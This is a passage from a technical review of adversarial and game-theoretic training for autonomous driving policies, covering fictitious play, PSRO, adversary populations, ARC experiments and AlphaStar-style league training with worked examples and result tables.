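However, the driver becomes robust to a different mix of attacks. If cut-ins in the gap game carry a realism bonus of 0.2, the equilibrium share of long gaps falls from 54% to 38%. The driver's chance of surviving hard braking is then 0.408, below the 0.531 it could have guaranteed.

The theorem no longer applies if the bonus depends on what the driver does. Srinivasan and colleagues' adversary loses reward when it crashes alone but gains some when both cars crash, and changing the driver's reward can't make this game zero-sum without also changing the driver's best responses. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also uses a general-sum objective, to focus the adversary on collisions, although its adversary attacks the car's observations and not the traffic. Wei and colleagues expect their alternating scheme to converge towards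 a robust policy, but Robinson's theorem would not support that expectation even if each side trained against the other's average, because the rewards in their scheme don't sum to zero either.

Such training need not cycle. Wang notes that, under some technical conditions, fictitious play converges in games where one side has only two strategies, so a cycle like Shapley's needs at least three on each side. Chen, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, use potential games, where fictitious play also converges. In these games, a single shared function tracks what each player gains by changing its strategy. However, they wanted to reproduce how people negotiate junctions without traffic lights, so none of the cars was trying to cause a failure.

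### Replacing the calculations with networks

Fictitious play needs a best response and an average, and neither is easy to compute when a policy is a neural network and a drive lasts hundreds of steps. Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced in 2015, learns both. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response to the opponent's average, and supervised learning approximates the player's own average. After round k the update is

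new average = k/(k + 1) · old average + 1/(k + 1) · best response.

The sum means that the player picks a policy at random at the start of each drive. With probability 1/(k + 1) it uses the new policy for the whole drive, and otherwise it uses the old average.

Neural fictitious self-play, from 2016, gives each side two networks and a memory. Ma and colleagues adapted it to vehicle control with both sides taking turns:

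1. The driver's best-response network trains for five updates against the adversary's average network, which stays fixed.
2. The driver's states and actions from these drives go into its memory.
3. The driver's average network trains to reproduce the actions in the memory, given the states.
4. The adversary goes through the same three steps against the driver's updated average network.

The memory is a reservoir, a fixed-size sample in which every example so far has the same chance of being included. Once it holds N examples, the t-th example enters with probability N/t and replaces a stored one at random. Ma and colleagues used a reservoir of 20,000. After 200,000 examples, it would contain about as many from the first tenth of training as from the last. A memory of the same size that discarded the oldest examples first would contain only the last tenth.

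A network trained to imitate single actions can reproduce a random choice that is made once per drive. Suppose the memory contains seven drives with a long gap for every six with a short one. At the opening decision, the average network learns to choose the long gap with probability 7/13. Later in the drive, all the examples with a long gap come from drivers that kept a long gap throughout, so the network learns to keep it.

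This works only if the network can represent two separate choices. Ma and colleagues' average network outputs a Gaussian, which has a single peak. If the long gap were 40 metres and the short one 10, the best-fitting Gaussian would peak at about 26 metres, a gap that no driver in the memory had kept.

*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) avoids both parts of the problem. Its policies are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action over several steps and can represent action distributions with many peaks. It keeps every past best response instead of using an average network, and draws opponents from this pool with the weights implied by the update formula.

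### Solving a table of past opponents

Fictitious play gives every past opponent the same weight, including early ones that later opponents have made irrelevant. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), calculate the weights instead.

1. Each side starts with a pool of one or more policies.
2. The simulator runs every driver against every adversary and records the average scores in a table, which is a cross-play matrix.
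3. A solver turns the table into a weight for each policy.
4. A new driver trains by reinforcement learning against adversaries drawn with these weights, and a new adversary trains against the weighted drivers.
5. Both join their pools, and the procedure repeats until neither side finds an improvement.

The rule in step 3 determines which algorithm results. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives alternating best responses. Equal weights give fictitious play, as *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) explains. Using the Nash equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003 for planning against an opponent with very many strategies.

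In the gap game, double oracle takes three rounds.

1. The pools contain the long gap and hard braking. The adversary's best response is to cut in, while the driver can't improve on the long gap.
2. The table has one row, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so the adversary puts all its weight on cutting in. The driver's best response is the short gap.
3. All four strategies are now present. Solving the table gives the long gap a weight of 7/13 and braking a weight of 5/13. Against these mixtures every option scores 0.531, so neither side can improve and the procedure stops.

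The table contains every strategy, so its solution is the equilibrium of the whole game. If the emptier lane were available, it would also be found in the third round, because it scores 0.55 against the adversary's mixture.

According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with Nash weights reaches an equilibrium of any finite zero-sum game if training always has some chance of finding an improvement where one exists. But the pools may have to include every strategy first, and in games with hidden information double oracle can need exponentially many rounds. The guarantee applies only to two-player games, according to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), so it would not cover several adversarial cars with separate rewards.

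Unlike equal weights, Nash weights can change abruptly and can leave an opponent out altogether. In the example, the weight on braking goes from 1 to 0 to 5/13. A neural driver in the second round would train only against cut-ins, and if it started from a copy of the earlier driver, it could forget how to respond to braking. The method in the 2017 paper therefore gives every opponent in the pool a minimum probability.

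### What the guarantee covers in a car

In all these methods, the guarantee applies to a mixture of policies. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) describes PSRO's final output as a distribution from which a player draws one policy at the start of each episode.

The guarantee of 0.531 is an average over trips, so it is weaker for a car's passenger than it sounds. In the gap game, 54% of trips would use the long gap, and a cut-in on any of those trips would prevent a safe finish 70% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary can't tell which driver it has met, although another road user could see the size of the gap within seconds. Installing the best single driver from the pool avoids the random draw but guarantees only 0.3.

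The best reason to use these methods in driving may therefore be that they supply training opponents. A single driver that reacts to what it sees and has trained against a well-chosen mixture of attacks may not need to randomise. The convergence theorems do not cover that driver's worst case, so a developer would have to measure it with new adversaries trained against the network that the car will run.

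*COvolve* uses language models to write urban driving scenes in CARLA and policies to drive in them. The models write each new scene, with other cars that may brake abruptly or run red lights, to defeat the current equilibrium mixture of driving policies. They then write a new policy, and the system computes the next mixture from a payoff table with 100 drives per cell. Only the scene side follows PSRO, because each new policy responds to just the newest scene.

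On the generated scenes, the latest policy did worse on earlier scenes than the equilibrium mixture, which is the pattern that forgetting would produce. That comparison favours the mixture, since the solver chose its weights using the same scenes. In Town02, a map that played no part in training, the success rates were:

| What drives the car | Success rate in Town02 |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium mixture | 0.71 |
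| Latest policy | 0.62 |
| Equal mixture of all policies | 0.13 |

The difference between the first two is weak evidence, given two runs and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09. The failure of the equal mixture is much clearer. These policies didn't come from fictitious play, but the average in fictitious play has the same weakness, because a first driver that can barely steer still makes up a twentieth of it after 20 rounds.

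### Imperfect best responses and growing pools

Robinson's theorem assumes exact best responses. Karthikeyan and Pant rely on a later generalisation that allows approximate ones if their errors and the step sizes both shrink to zero, with the step sizes shrinking slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Equal averaging, with steps of 1/(k + 1), meets the step-size condition, but a fixed training budget per round gives no reason to expect the errors to shrink to zero.

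Their experiments on simulated car racing show how much the choice of learning algorithm matters. They ran every algorithm inside the same fictitious play loop and varied only how best responses were learned. Cars using TD3 and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, reached low measured exploitability, yet the TD3 cars often drove in circles and the SAC cars frequently left the track. Low measured exploitability is weak evidence of good driving here, because an opponent that has learned equally little will not find much to exploit.

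Karthikeyan and Pant's diffusion policies did better than Q-score matching (QSM), another diffusion-based learner. When starting behind the leader, they closed the gap or overtook in 12 of 20 races, while QSM did so in 3 of 20. Against unseen opponents, they crashed in 4 of 20 races, while QSM crashed in 11 of 20. Both learners used fictitious play, so these results can't show whether it works better than training against the latest opponent. Karthikeyan and Pant also model racing as a general-sum game, in which each car is rewarded for its position relative to the other and penalised for collisions.

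The other obstacle is the amount of simulation PSRO needs. With 20 policies on each side and 500 drives per cell, its table takes 200,000 drives, and the next pair of policies adds 41 cells and 20,500 more drives. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that these simulations take up more of PSRO's running time than training new policies does. Its method avoids the table and limits the number of past strategies it keeps. Neural fictitious self-play needs only two networks and a reservoir per side however long it runs, but its results depend on how well the average network imitates past behavior.

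### Tests on vehicles

No driving study appears to have trained a policy with neural fictitious self-play or full PSRO against learned adversarial traffic and then tested the average policy against a new adversary. Existing experiments each cover part of this procedure.

Ma and colleagues compared neural fictitious self-play with RARL, although their adversary only disturbed the car's own steering and acceleration. They trained a driver with each method under two rewards, one zero-sum and one that gave the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbances below a limit. They then froze each driver and trained an adversary against it. The driver trained by fictitious self-play with the bonus never failed and kept a return of about 400, while the performance of a driver trained without an adversary deteriorated quickly. Over all their tests, zero-sum fictitious self-play and both versions of RARL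 performed poorly.

The successful combination is therefore the one that Robinson's theorem doesn't cover. The bonus also depends on the driver, because a drive ends when the car leaves the road. By the published formulas, the bonus was worth up to 6 per time step, while the driver could earn at most 3.5. An adversary could therefore collect more by letting the drive continue than by forcing the car off the road, so part of the improvement may come from a milder opponent. RARL had the same bonus and did worse, which suggests that averaging also helped. But in the test with a new adversary, Ma and colleagues used the driver's best-response network, not its average network, so even a zero-sum version of that test would not have measured what the theory guarantees.

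*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* describes how ADV-0 keeps a queue of the driver's past trajectories for each scene. The adversary samples from this queue when it estimates how well an attack will work, so it responds to an average of recent drivers, as in fictitious play with a short memory. The driver still trains against only the current adversary.

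*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) trained a driving policy to merge onto a motorway among rule-based cars and copies of its own past versions. Its rate of successful merges rose from 63% to 98%. The other cars were trying to merge or keep their lanes, not to make the policy fail, so the improvement shows the benefit of varied traffic more than any protection against cycling.

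The closest test of forgetting is *AgilePE* (2026), which trained a pursuer drone and an evader drone in simulation, first with plain self-play and then with fictitious self-play. Plain self-play collapsed into a narrow set of strategies. With fictitious self-play, *AgilePE* reports, the drones no longer forgot earlier tactics in the same way, and they also held up against scripted opponents not used in training. Another version chose past opponents by difficulty. The experiment supports fictitious self-play as a remedy for forgetting old opponents, but it can't show how the method affects everyday driving, because the two drones flew in open air with no lanes or ordinary traffic.

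## Populations of adversaries trained side by side

Fictitious play and PSRO train the driver against saved opponents that no longer learn. A developer can instead train several adversaries at once, all of which keep adapting to the current driver. The driver has to cope with every one of them. However, this population doesn't keep earlier versions of the adversaries, so if they all stop braking hard, the driver no longer practises against hard braking.

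### One driver, many learning opponents

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give a simple version of the algorithm:

1. The driver and n adversaries start from random parameters.
2. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks one adversary, each with probability 1/n, and keeps it until the episode ends.
3. After a batch of episodes, the driver's parameters move to raise its return over the whole batch.
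4. Each adversary's parameters move to lower the driver's return, using only the episodes in which that adversary took part.

The objective is

max over π of min over ν₁, …, νₙ of (1/n) · [ J(π, ν₁) + … + J(π, νₙ) ].

A population of adversaries can present a different steady disturbance from one episode to the next, which a single adversary usually can't. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east in a wind from the north or the south. If one adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. An adversary that draws a new direction at every time step is no better, because its pushes cancel out. With two adversaries, the robot meets a steady wind from one side in some episodes and from the other side in the rest, so it has to learn to handle both.

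The population should also damp cycling, because each adversary contributes only 1/n of the driver's objective. Suppose the driver in the gap game can also choose the emptier lane, and 13 adversaries all start by braking, with one retraining per round. The driver keeps the long gap while the adversaries switch one at a time to cutting in. When five are still braking, the emptier lane becomes the driver's best response, with a 0.55 chance of a safe finish compared with 0.531 for either gap. Both attacks then do equally well, so no adversary gains by changing and the switching ends. With a single adversary, the driver would have kept switching between gaps.

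This result depends on the adversaries retraining at different times. If all 13 retrain in the same round, they face the same driver and have the same best response, so they all switch to cutting in and the four-step loop returns. Small gradient steps don't prevent cycling either. In the game f = xy, the driver responds to the average of the adversaries' positions, and since every adversary moves by −ηx, the average does too. The driver and the average adversary therefore circle as a single pair would. A population damps the cycling only if its members respond differently to the same driver, for example because some get stuck on an older attack.

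### ARC: a car that follows another car

Kuutti and colleagues tested a population on a car-following task in ARC. The driver controls the gas and brake of a car on a highway, and the adversary controls the car in front. The driver's network receives its own speed, its speed relative to the lead car and the time headway (the distance to the lead car divided by the driver's speed). The network first learned by imitating a simulated expert that kept a two-second headway.

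The adversary could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and it had to keep its speed between 12 and 30 m/s. Its reward at each step was 1 divided by the headway, capped at 100, so the reward was higher when it got the driver to follow closely or crash.

The driver had no reward of its own. The adversary's network received the driver's chosen action as an input, which let the optimiser pass gradients back through it and adjust the driver directly to raise the adversary's loss. For each training state, ARC's penalty for leaving the imitation policy, called a distillation penalty, added

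λ · |driver's action − original policy's action|

to the driver's loss, with λ = 50,000. Training ran in n parallel simulations with a different adversary in each. All of them updated one shared driver, while each adversary learned only from its own simulation. Both sides learned simultaneously, so ARC does not test alternating training directly.

After training, the team froze each driver and trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each. The table shows the average number of collisions in one of these 2,500-episode attacks, along with results from ordinary traffic.

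| Driver | Collisions with a fresh adversary | Episodes before the first collision | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Average headway in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | 800 | 245 | 0 | 1.99 s |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 0 | – | 0 | 21.08 s |
| One fixed adversary | 2,490 | 3 | 55 | 3.30 s |
| 1 learning adversary | 1,150 | 16 | 0 | 2.02 s |
| 5 learning adversaries | 456 | 538 | 0 | 1.99 s |
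| 10 learning adversaries | 224 | 532 | 0 | 1.99 s |
| 25 learning adversaries | 78 | 1,146 | 0 | 1.99 s |
| 50 learning adversaries | 320 | 775 | 0 | 1.99 s |

The only driver that never crashed was trained without the penalty, and it is useless because it learned to stay an average of 585 metres behind the lead car, a headway of 21 seconds. This is an extreme case of the caution that Mei and colleagues warn about, yet the driver would rank first in a test that counts only collisions.

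With the penalty, tuning against one fixed adversary made the driver much worse. New adversaries caused a collision in nearly every episode, and the driver crashed 55 times in ordinary traffic, where the original policy had never crashed. The penalty may have failed here because it could cover only the narrow range of states that a single fixed adversary produces.

Letting that one adversary learn removed the crashes in ordinary traffic, but the driver was still easier to exploit than the original policy and had 1,150 collisions to the original's 800. Only drivers trained with five or more adversaries improved on the original. With 25 adversaries, collisions fell by 90% and the driver kept the same average headway.

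Kuutti and colleagues suggest that training against 50 adversaries worked less well than training against 25 because the total was fixed at 2,500 episodes. The driver therefore had about 50 episodes against each adversary instead of 100, which may have been too few to learn to counter each one. They expect larger populations to help if the total number of episodes also grows, but they did not test this. Chance may also have contributed, because each result appears to come from a single trained driver.

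The experiment also changed the number of parallel simulations along with the number of adversaries. A driver with 25 adversaries learns from 25 simulations at once, which could steady its training even if all the adversaries were identical. A run with 25 copies of one adversary would have separated the two effects.

### Swapping adversaries between runs

Vinitsky and colleagues looked for overfitting more directly, using three simulated robots (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant). The adversary added its own commands to the robot's motor commands, with at most a quarter of the robot's strength. The team trained robot-adversary pairs from several random starts, then tested each robot against adversaries from the other runs.

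Robots trained with one adversary scored well against their own and very poorly against those from other runs. The final training reward did not reveal this weakness because it was measured only against each robot's own adversary. Robots trained with three adversaries did well against nearly all the adversaries. The scores for three adversaries are averages, so a single dangerous one could go unnoticed. These adversaries could also have been weaker, so the team tested the robots without adversaries in eight settings with altered friction. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs.

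| Robot | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The benefit of a population is large for Hopper, moderate for Half-Cheetah and negligible for Ant. In separate tests that varied mass and friction, Hopper did slightly worse with one adversary than with none. Pinto and colleagues had found that a single adversary helped. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the results differ because Pinto and colleagues' method, RARL, used hand-picked points of attack on the robot's body.

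A swap is also an easier test than the one in ARC, which trains a fresh adversary against the policy under test. The swapped-in adversary learned to defeat a different robot, so a policy that performs well in swaps may still be highly exploitable.

### How many adversaries, and how much training for each

Vinitsky and colleagues found that on the Hopper task, robustness rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then roughly declined as the number increased to eleven. As in ARC, the adversaries shared a fixed training budget. They suspect that the Hopper policy learned to exploit adversaries with too little training, but did not establish this as the cause.

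Czempin and Gleave removed the shared budget. They alternated between training all the opponents against a frozen protagonist and training the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. Every policy got the same number of time steps, so training with n opponents takes n + 1 times as many steps as the protagonist's own training. They measured robustness by how long a new adversary had to train before it outperformed the trained protagonist.

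In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. A fresh adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to learn to beat policies that had trained for 25 million steps in ordinary self-play. It generally needed more steps as the population of training opponents grew from 20 to 80, and almost twice as many at 80 as against self-play. For this extra protection, the defender did about 80 times as much training on opponents as on the protagonist.

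The protection was also temporary. Adversaries that kept training eventually outperformed the population-trained policies on average, while those attacking self-play policies got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave think training an adversary against self-play policies may be less stable. By their measure, population training delays a successful attack but doesn't necessarily lower the score an adversary can reach with longer training.

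In Simple Push, however, where one player tries to find out which of two landmarks is the other's target, two opponents protected the policy about as well as 16. Czempin and Gleave conclude that the number of opponents needed probably depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on the size of its state space. If so, a car that only follows another may need far fewer adversaries than one that crosses busy junctions.

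Populations far larger than ARC's still helped in Laser Tag, which is consistent with the explanation that ARC's 50 adversaries had too little training, but the games are too different to confirm it. Karthikeyan and Pant list the same difficulties for population methods in general: extra computation, diminishing returns, sensitivity to how the adversaries are tuned, and under-trained members when each round has a limited budget.

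### How a population collapses into near-copies

Adding adversaries helps only if they find different attacks, and the basic algorithm doesn't reward them for doing so. They use the same reward and learning method and train against the same driver, so they tend to converge on whichever failure is easiest to find. Vinitsky and colleagues relied on random initial parameters and gradient noise to make their adversaries differ.

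Random starts can fail to produce a rare attack, even with many adversaries. Suppose each adversary independently has a probability p of learning a particular attack. The chance that none of n adversaries learns it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1, this is 59% with five adversaries and 7% with 25. For p = 0.01, it is 78% with 25. ARC's adversaries may have been less independent than this, because ARC pretrained only five, so the larger populations presumably started with duplicates.

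*VCAT* describes the same problem in a single attacker. Once the attacker finds one weakness in the driver, it keeps exploiting that weakness and stops looking for others. When crashes are rare, it may never find an effective attack. The attacker is stuck on one strategy against a frozen driver, so this repetition, which the paper calls a loop, isn't cycling in the sense used here.

The remedy is to give the attacker a curiosity bonus. The attacker trains with two extra networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns to predict the first one's output. The bonus equals the squared prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar states. Both networks take their input from a third network that estimates the driver's future return, so the bonus favours situations that are new in ways relevant to that return.

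In experiments on three kinds of junction, the plain attacker, trained with proximal policy optimisation, caused crashes in 21.6%, 7.3% and 2.2% of drives. Adding only the estimate of the driver's return hardly changed these rates. Adding the curiosity bonus as well raised them to 83.4%, 23.8% and 46.0%. The driver's actions also covered a wider range under this last attacker.

There is weaker evidence that the resulting driver is more robust. After training against the frozen curious attacker, it avoided crashes in 89% to 97% of drives against another learned attacker, depending on the junction. Drivers trained against a different learned attacker avoided crashes in only 8% to 82% of drives against the curious one. However, the attackers in the two comparisons differ in strength, and *VCAT* did not train a new curious attacker against the hardened driver.

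Curiosity also wouldn't necessarily keep a population diverse, because it rewards each attacker for reaching states that are new to that attacker. Five curious adversaries could explore the same states in the same order. Rewarding differences between agents addresses this directly. *MAPLE* (2026) does so for the traffic around a driving policy, although these vehicles are not adversaries. It summarises each agent's behaviour as a list of numbers and adds a reward equal to the average distance between pairs of lists:

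[2 / (n(n − 1))] · sum over pairs i < j of ‖Γᵢ − Γⱼ‖₁.

Here Γᵢ is the list of numbers for agent i, and ‖ ‖₁ sums the absolute differences between two lists. The choice of numbers matters because adversaries could earn such a reward by differing in ways that pose no new problem for the driver, such as their speed long before an attack.

*Adv-BMT* (2025) sampled six adversarial driving trajectories per scene from each of several generators, and its diversity measures suggest that the earlier generators collapsed to nearly the same trajectory each time. These were repeated samples from one generator, not separately trained adversaries, but the effect on a driving policy would be similar, since six near-copies give it little more practice than one.

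Similar attacks can reflect a weakness in the driver rather than a failed search. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), a search rewarded only for collisions found six types of attack. It mostly found cut-ins against a planner called DiffusionDrive, but a wider mix against another, SparseDrive. The paper concludes that DiffusionDrive is particularly vulnerable to cut-ins. With only two planners the evidence is limited, but it agrees with Vinitsky and colleagues, who expect all adversaries to become identical when there is only one way to make the driver fail. A developer can check by repairing the weakness and continuing to train. If the adversaries then find a variety of attacks, their similarity came from the driver. If they keep targeting the repaired weakness while a newly trained adversary finds another, the population has collapsed.

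### Newer driving studies

No driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated ARC's main comparison, which varies only the number of separately trained adversaries. Newer work tests drivers against attacks from other methods, much as Vinitsky and colleagues did with their swaps. Two such studies, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (SAGE) and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (ADV-0), report the following collision rates.

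| Driver trained with | SAGE study: CAT attacks | SAGE study: rule-based attacks | ADV-0 study: CAT attacks | ADV-0 study: heuristic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 31.3% | 26.1% |
| Rule-based or heuristic adversary | 34.8% | 29.3% | 31.1% | 27.9% |
| The study's own method | 30.7% | 33.4% | 27.1% | 21.7% |

In the SAGE study, the CAT driver did best against CAT attacks, and the driver trained on rule-based attacks did best against rule-based attacks. This is the same pattern of overfitting that the swaps showed, although results varied by up to five percentage points between runs. The SAGE driver, which had more varied training, came second in both tests.

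The ADV-0 study found no such home advantage. Its heuristic-trained driver crashed slightly more often under heuristic attacks than the CAT driver did, and the ADV-0 driver had the lowest crash rate against both kinds of attack. These results are averages over six learning algorithms, so they deserve somewhat more weight. They give little support to the paper's claim that drivers trained by other methods often do well against the attacks they trained on and worse against unfamiliar ones.

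Both studies favour varied attacks and get them from a trajectory generator instead of a population. In ADV-0, a lower τ concentrates training on the worst attacks, and the driver did best at a moderate value, τ = 0.1. This agrees with the older finding that a driver shouldn't train against a single worst attack, but the paper suggests another reason: an adversary that is too strong early on overwhelms the driver.

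*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses one network for both the normal drivers and the adversaries. In scenes with 32 vehicles, half drive normally and half act as "probers". A prober earns a bonus when its three nearest neighbours become less certain what to do. The method measures this uncertainty as the disagreement between five runs of the network with random parts switched off. Probers are only loosely adversarial, because they don't try to cause crashes.

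The resulting driver transferred better than one from ordinary self-play. Its success score, which counts agents that reach their goal without a collision, rose from 97.97% to 99.12% on nuPlan and from 78.03% to 82.39% on Argoverse 2, two datasets that it hadn't trained on. On Waymo scenes, the source of its training data, the score rose only from 99.29% to 99.41%, while the collision rate rose from 1.92% to 2.25%. (The score and the collision rate add up to more than 100%, so they must count collisions differently.)

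The score was 99.40% with a quarter of the vehicles as probers, 99.41% with half, and 99.04% with three quarters. Marvi and colleagues infer that the variety of probing matters more than the number of probers. This is plausible, but the experiment varied only the number, and more probers also meant fewer vehicles practising normal driving. The study shows better generalisation to new roads and traffic, but it does not show lower exploitability because no one trained a fresh adversary against the finished driver.

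### Overfitting and cycling

A driver has overfit to its own adversary if it does well against that adversary but badly against others that face the same limits. ARC tests for this with fresh adversaries, and Vinitsky and colleagues test for it by swapping adversaries. Both found that training against several adversaries reduced overfitting. The newer driving studies agree that variety helps, but they disagree about how strongly drivers overfit to one source of attacks.

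None of these experiments would have detected cycling, because it is a pattern over time and they tested only finished policies. A cycle would appear in a cross-play matrix of checkpoints. In ARC's run with 25 adversaries, the adversaries' average reward per step rose at first and then settled near 0.5, but this plateau does not rule out cycling. A reward of 0.5 corresponds to a headway of two seconds, which the original policy kept and the penalty encouraged. The average would settle there whenever collisions became rare, even if the adversaries kept rotating through old strategies.

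The two problems are connected, because a driver that fits one attack too closely gives the adversary a reason to switch. In the SAGE study, the best attack against the CAT driver is the rule-based one, and the best attack against the driver trained on rule-based attacks is CAT. If these were the only options, best responses would cycle, as in the gap game. The SAGE driver resembles the emptier lane. Its worst collision rate, 33.4%, is lower than the other two drivers' worst rates of 38.9% and 34.8%, but it is the best response only against a mix in which CAT supplies between about 50% and 86% of the attacks. Because results vary between runs, this is better as an illustration of how a varied population could stop a cycle than as evidence that driving has one.

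A population could also reduce overfitting and still cycle. Its members might differ enough at any moment to keep the driver from specialising, yet all drift from braking towards cut-ins and back. Testing this would require long runs with one adversary, 25 different adversaries and 25 copies of one adversary, with checkpoints saved throughout. If a cycle appeared with the single adversary and with the copies, but not with the different adversaries, that would show that diversity had stopped it.

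Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they have no compelling theory of why populations help. A population might approximate the equilibrium mixture, or just make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong. They ask whether populations would lose their advantage over a single adversary if that adversary received a random number as an extra input. If the number stayed the same for a whole episode, one network could brake in some drives and cut in during others. If this adversary worked as well as a population, the benefit would come from mixing attacks, and a developer could get it without training dozens of adversaries.

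## League training and the choice of opponents

In ARC, every adversary has the same task, and training keeps no copies of earlier versions. League training instead gives some learners the sole task of finding weaknesses in the others, and keeps frozen copies of all learners as possible opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They used it to train AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which many strategies beat one another in cycles. AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players.

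### Main agents and exploiters

Players of StarCraft II choose one of three races, each with its own units. AlphaStar's league had four learners per race: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All twelve started from networks trained to imitate human games.

| Learner | Trains against | A frozen copy joins the league | Returns to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and players it can no longer beat (15%) | At fixed intervals | Never |
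| Main exploiter | Current main agents | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After every copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After a copy, with a 25% chance |

In the gap game, a main exploiter facing a driver with a long gap would learn to cut in, and a frozen copy would join the league. The driver would then keep meeting cut-ins after shortening its gap, even if every current adversary had gone back to braking. The exploiter would restart training and might find a different attack. It doesn't have to be robust, because its only purpose is to expose a weakness.

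The remaining 15% of a main agent's games guard against forgetting. The system keeps re-estimating how each learner does against every saved player, and it brings back old opponents that the agent can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents and no strong past exploiters, those games go to self-play. After 44 days the league had created almost 900 players.

### Evidence on forgetting and cycling

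Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller setting with one map, one race and only main agents. The table lists each method's Elo, a rating based on games against a common set of test opponents, and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
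| Past versions, all equally often | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half current version, half harder past versions | 1540 | about 70% |

Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the one from the mixed schedule, but it lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. The mixed schedule, which serves as a rough joint-training test, kept the old skills without any loss of strength, so plain self-play's loss of those skills was probably mostly forgetting rather than a trade-off forced by the game. The comparison isn't exact, because each agent faced its own past versions. Training only on past versions also prevented forgetting, but it produced a much weaker agent.

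Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so part of the second gain may come from practice against similar players.

The full league also provides evidence on cycling that driving studies lack. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles among saved players, meaning triples in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, so most triples would include one anyway. But if saved players were divided in the same proportion, about one in 64 of all triples would contain only main agents, compared with about one in 15,000 of the cycles. The main agents therefore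 cycled very little, although the game itself has many cycles. The equilibrium mixture of all saved players also put most of its weight on recent ones, which would not happen if old strategies kept returning.

AlphaStar's results against human players don't measure its exploitability. It played under an anonymous account, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the results don't show how it would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for a weakness.

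### Weighting opponents by success rate

Fictitious self-play draws all past opponents equally often, so a strong learner spends many games beating weak ones. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) uses the learner's results to choose. If xᵢ is its current success rate against stored opponent i, then

probability of opponent i = f(xᵢ) / [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)].

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two choices for f. The first, (1 − x)ᵖ with p > 0, favours the opponents that beat the learner most often, and the second, x(1 − x), favours opponents near the learner's own level. AlphaStar normally used the first, but switched to the second for main exploiters and struggling main agents because a learner can also gain little from playing a much stronger opponent.

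Suppose a driver finishes safely in 90%, 50% and 10% of drives against three stored adversaries. With p = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07, so the hardest adversary gets 0.81/1.07, or 76%, of the drives. With x(1 − x), the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, and the middle adversary gets 58%. The last two columns add a fourth adversary that makes a crash unavoidable.

| Driver's success rate | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) | (1 − x)², four adversaries | x(1 − x), four adversaries |
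|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 21% | 0.5% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 58% | 12% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 21% | 39% | 21% |
| 0 | – | – | 48% | 0% |

The exponent p sets how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents. A large p approximates training against the worst case, while a p close to zero gives nearly equal weights. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, uses p = 1/2, which would give the three original adversaries weights of 16%, 36% and 48%. Only a fifth of its games use this weighting, and the rest are against the current policy.

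The success rates have to stay up to date. Under (1 − x)ᵖ, an opponent that the driver always survives gets no drives, so the training log would not show whether the driver later forgot how to handle it. AlphaStar and FootsiesGym both run separate evaluation games for this reason. Driving also has no winner, so a developer must decide what counts as success. If success only means avoiding a crash, a driver that barely moves will appear to have mastered every adversary.

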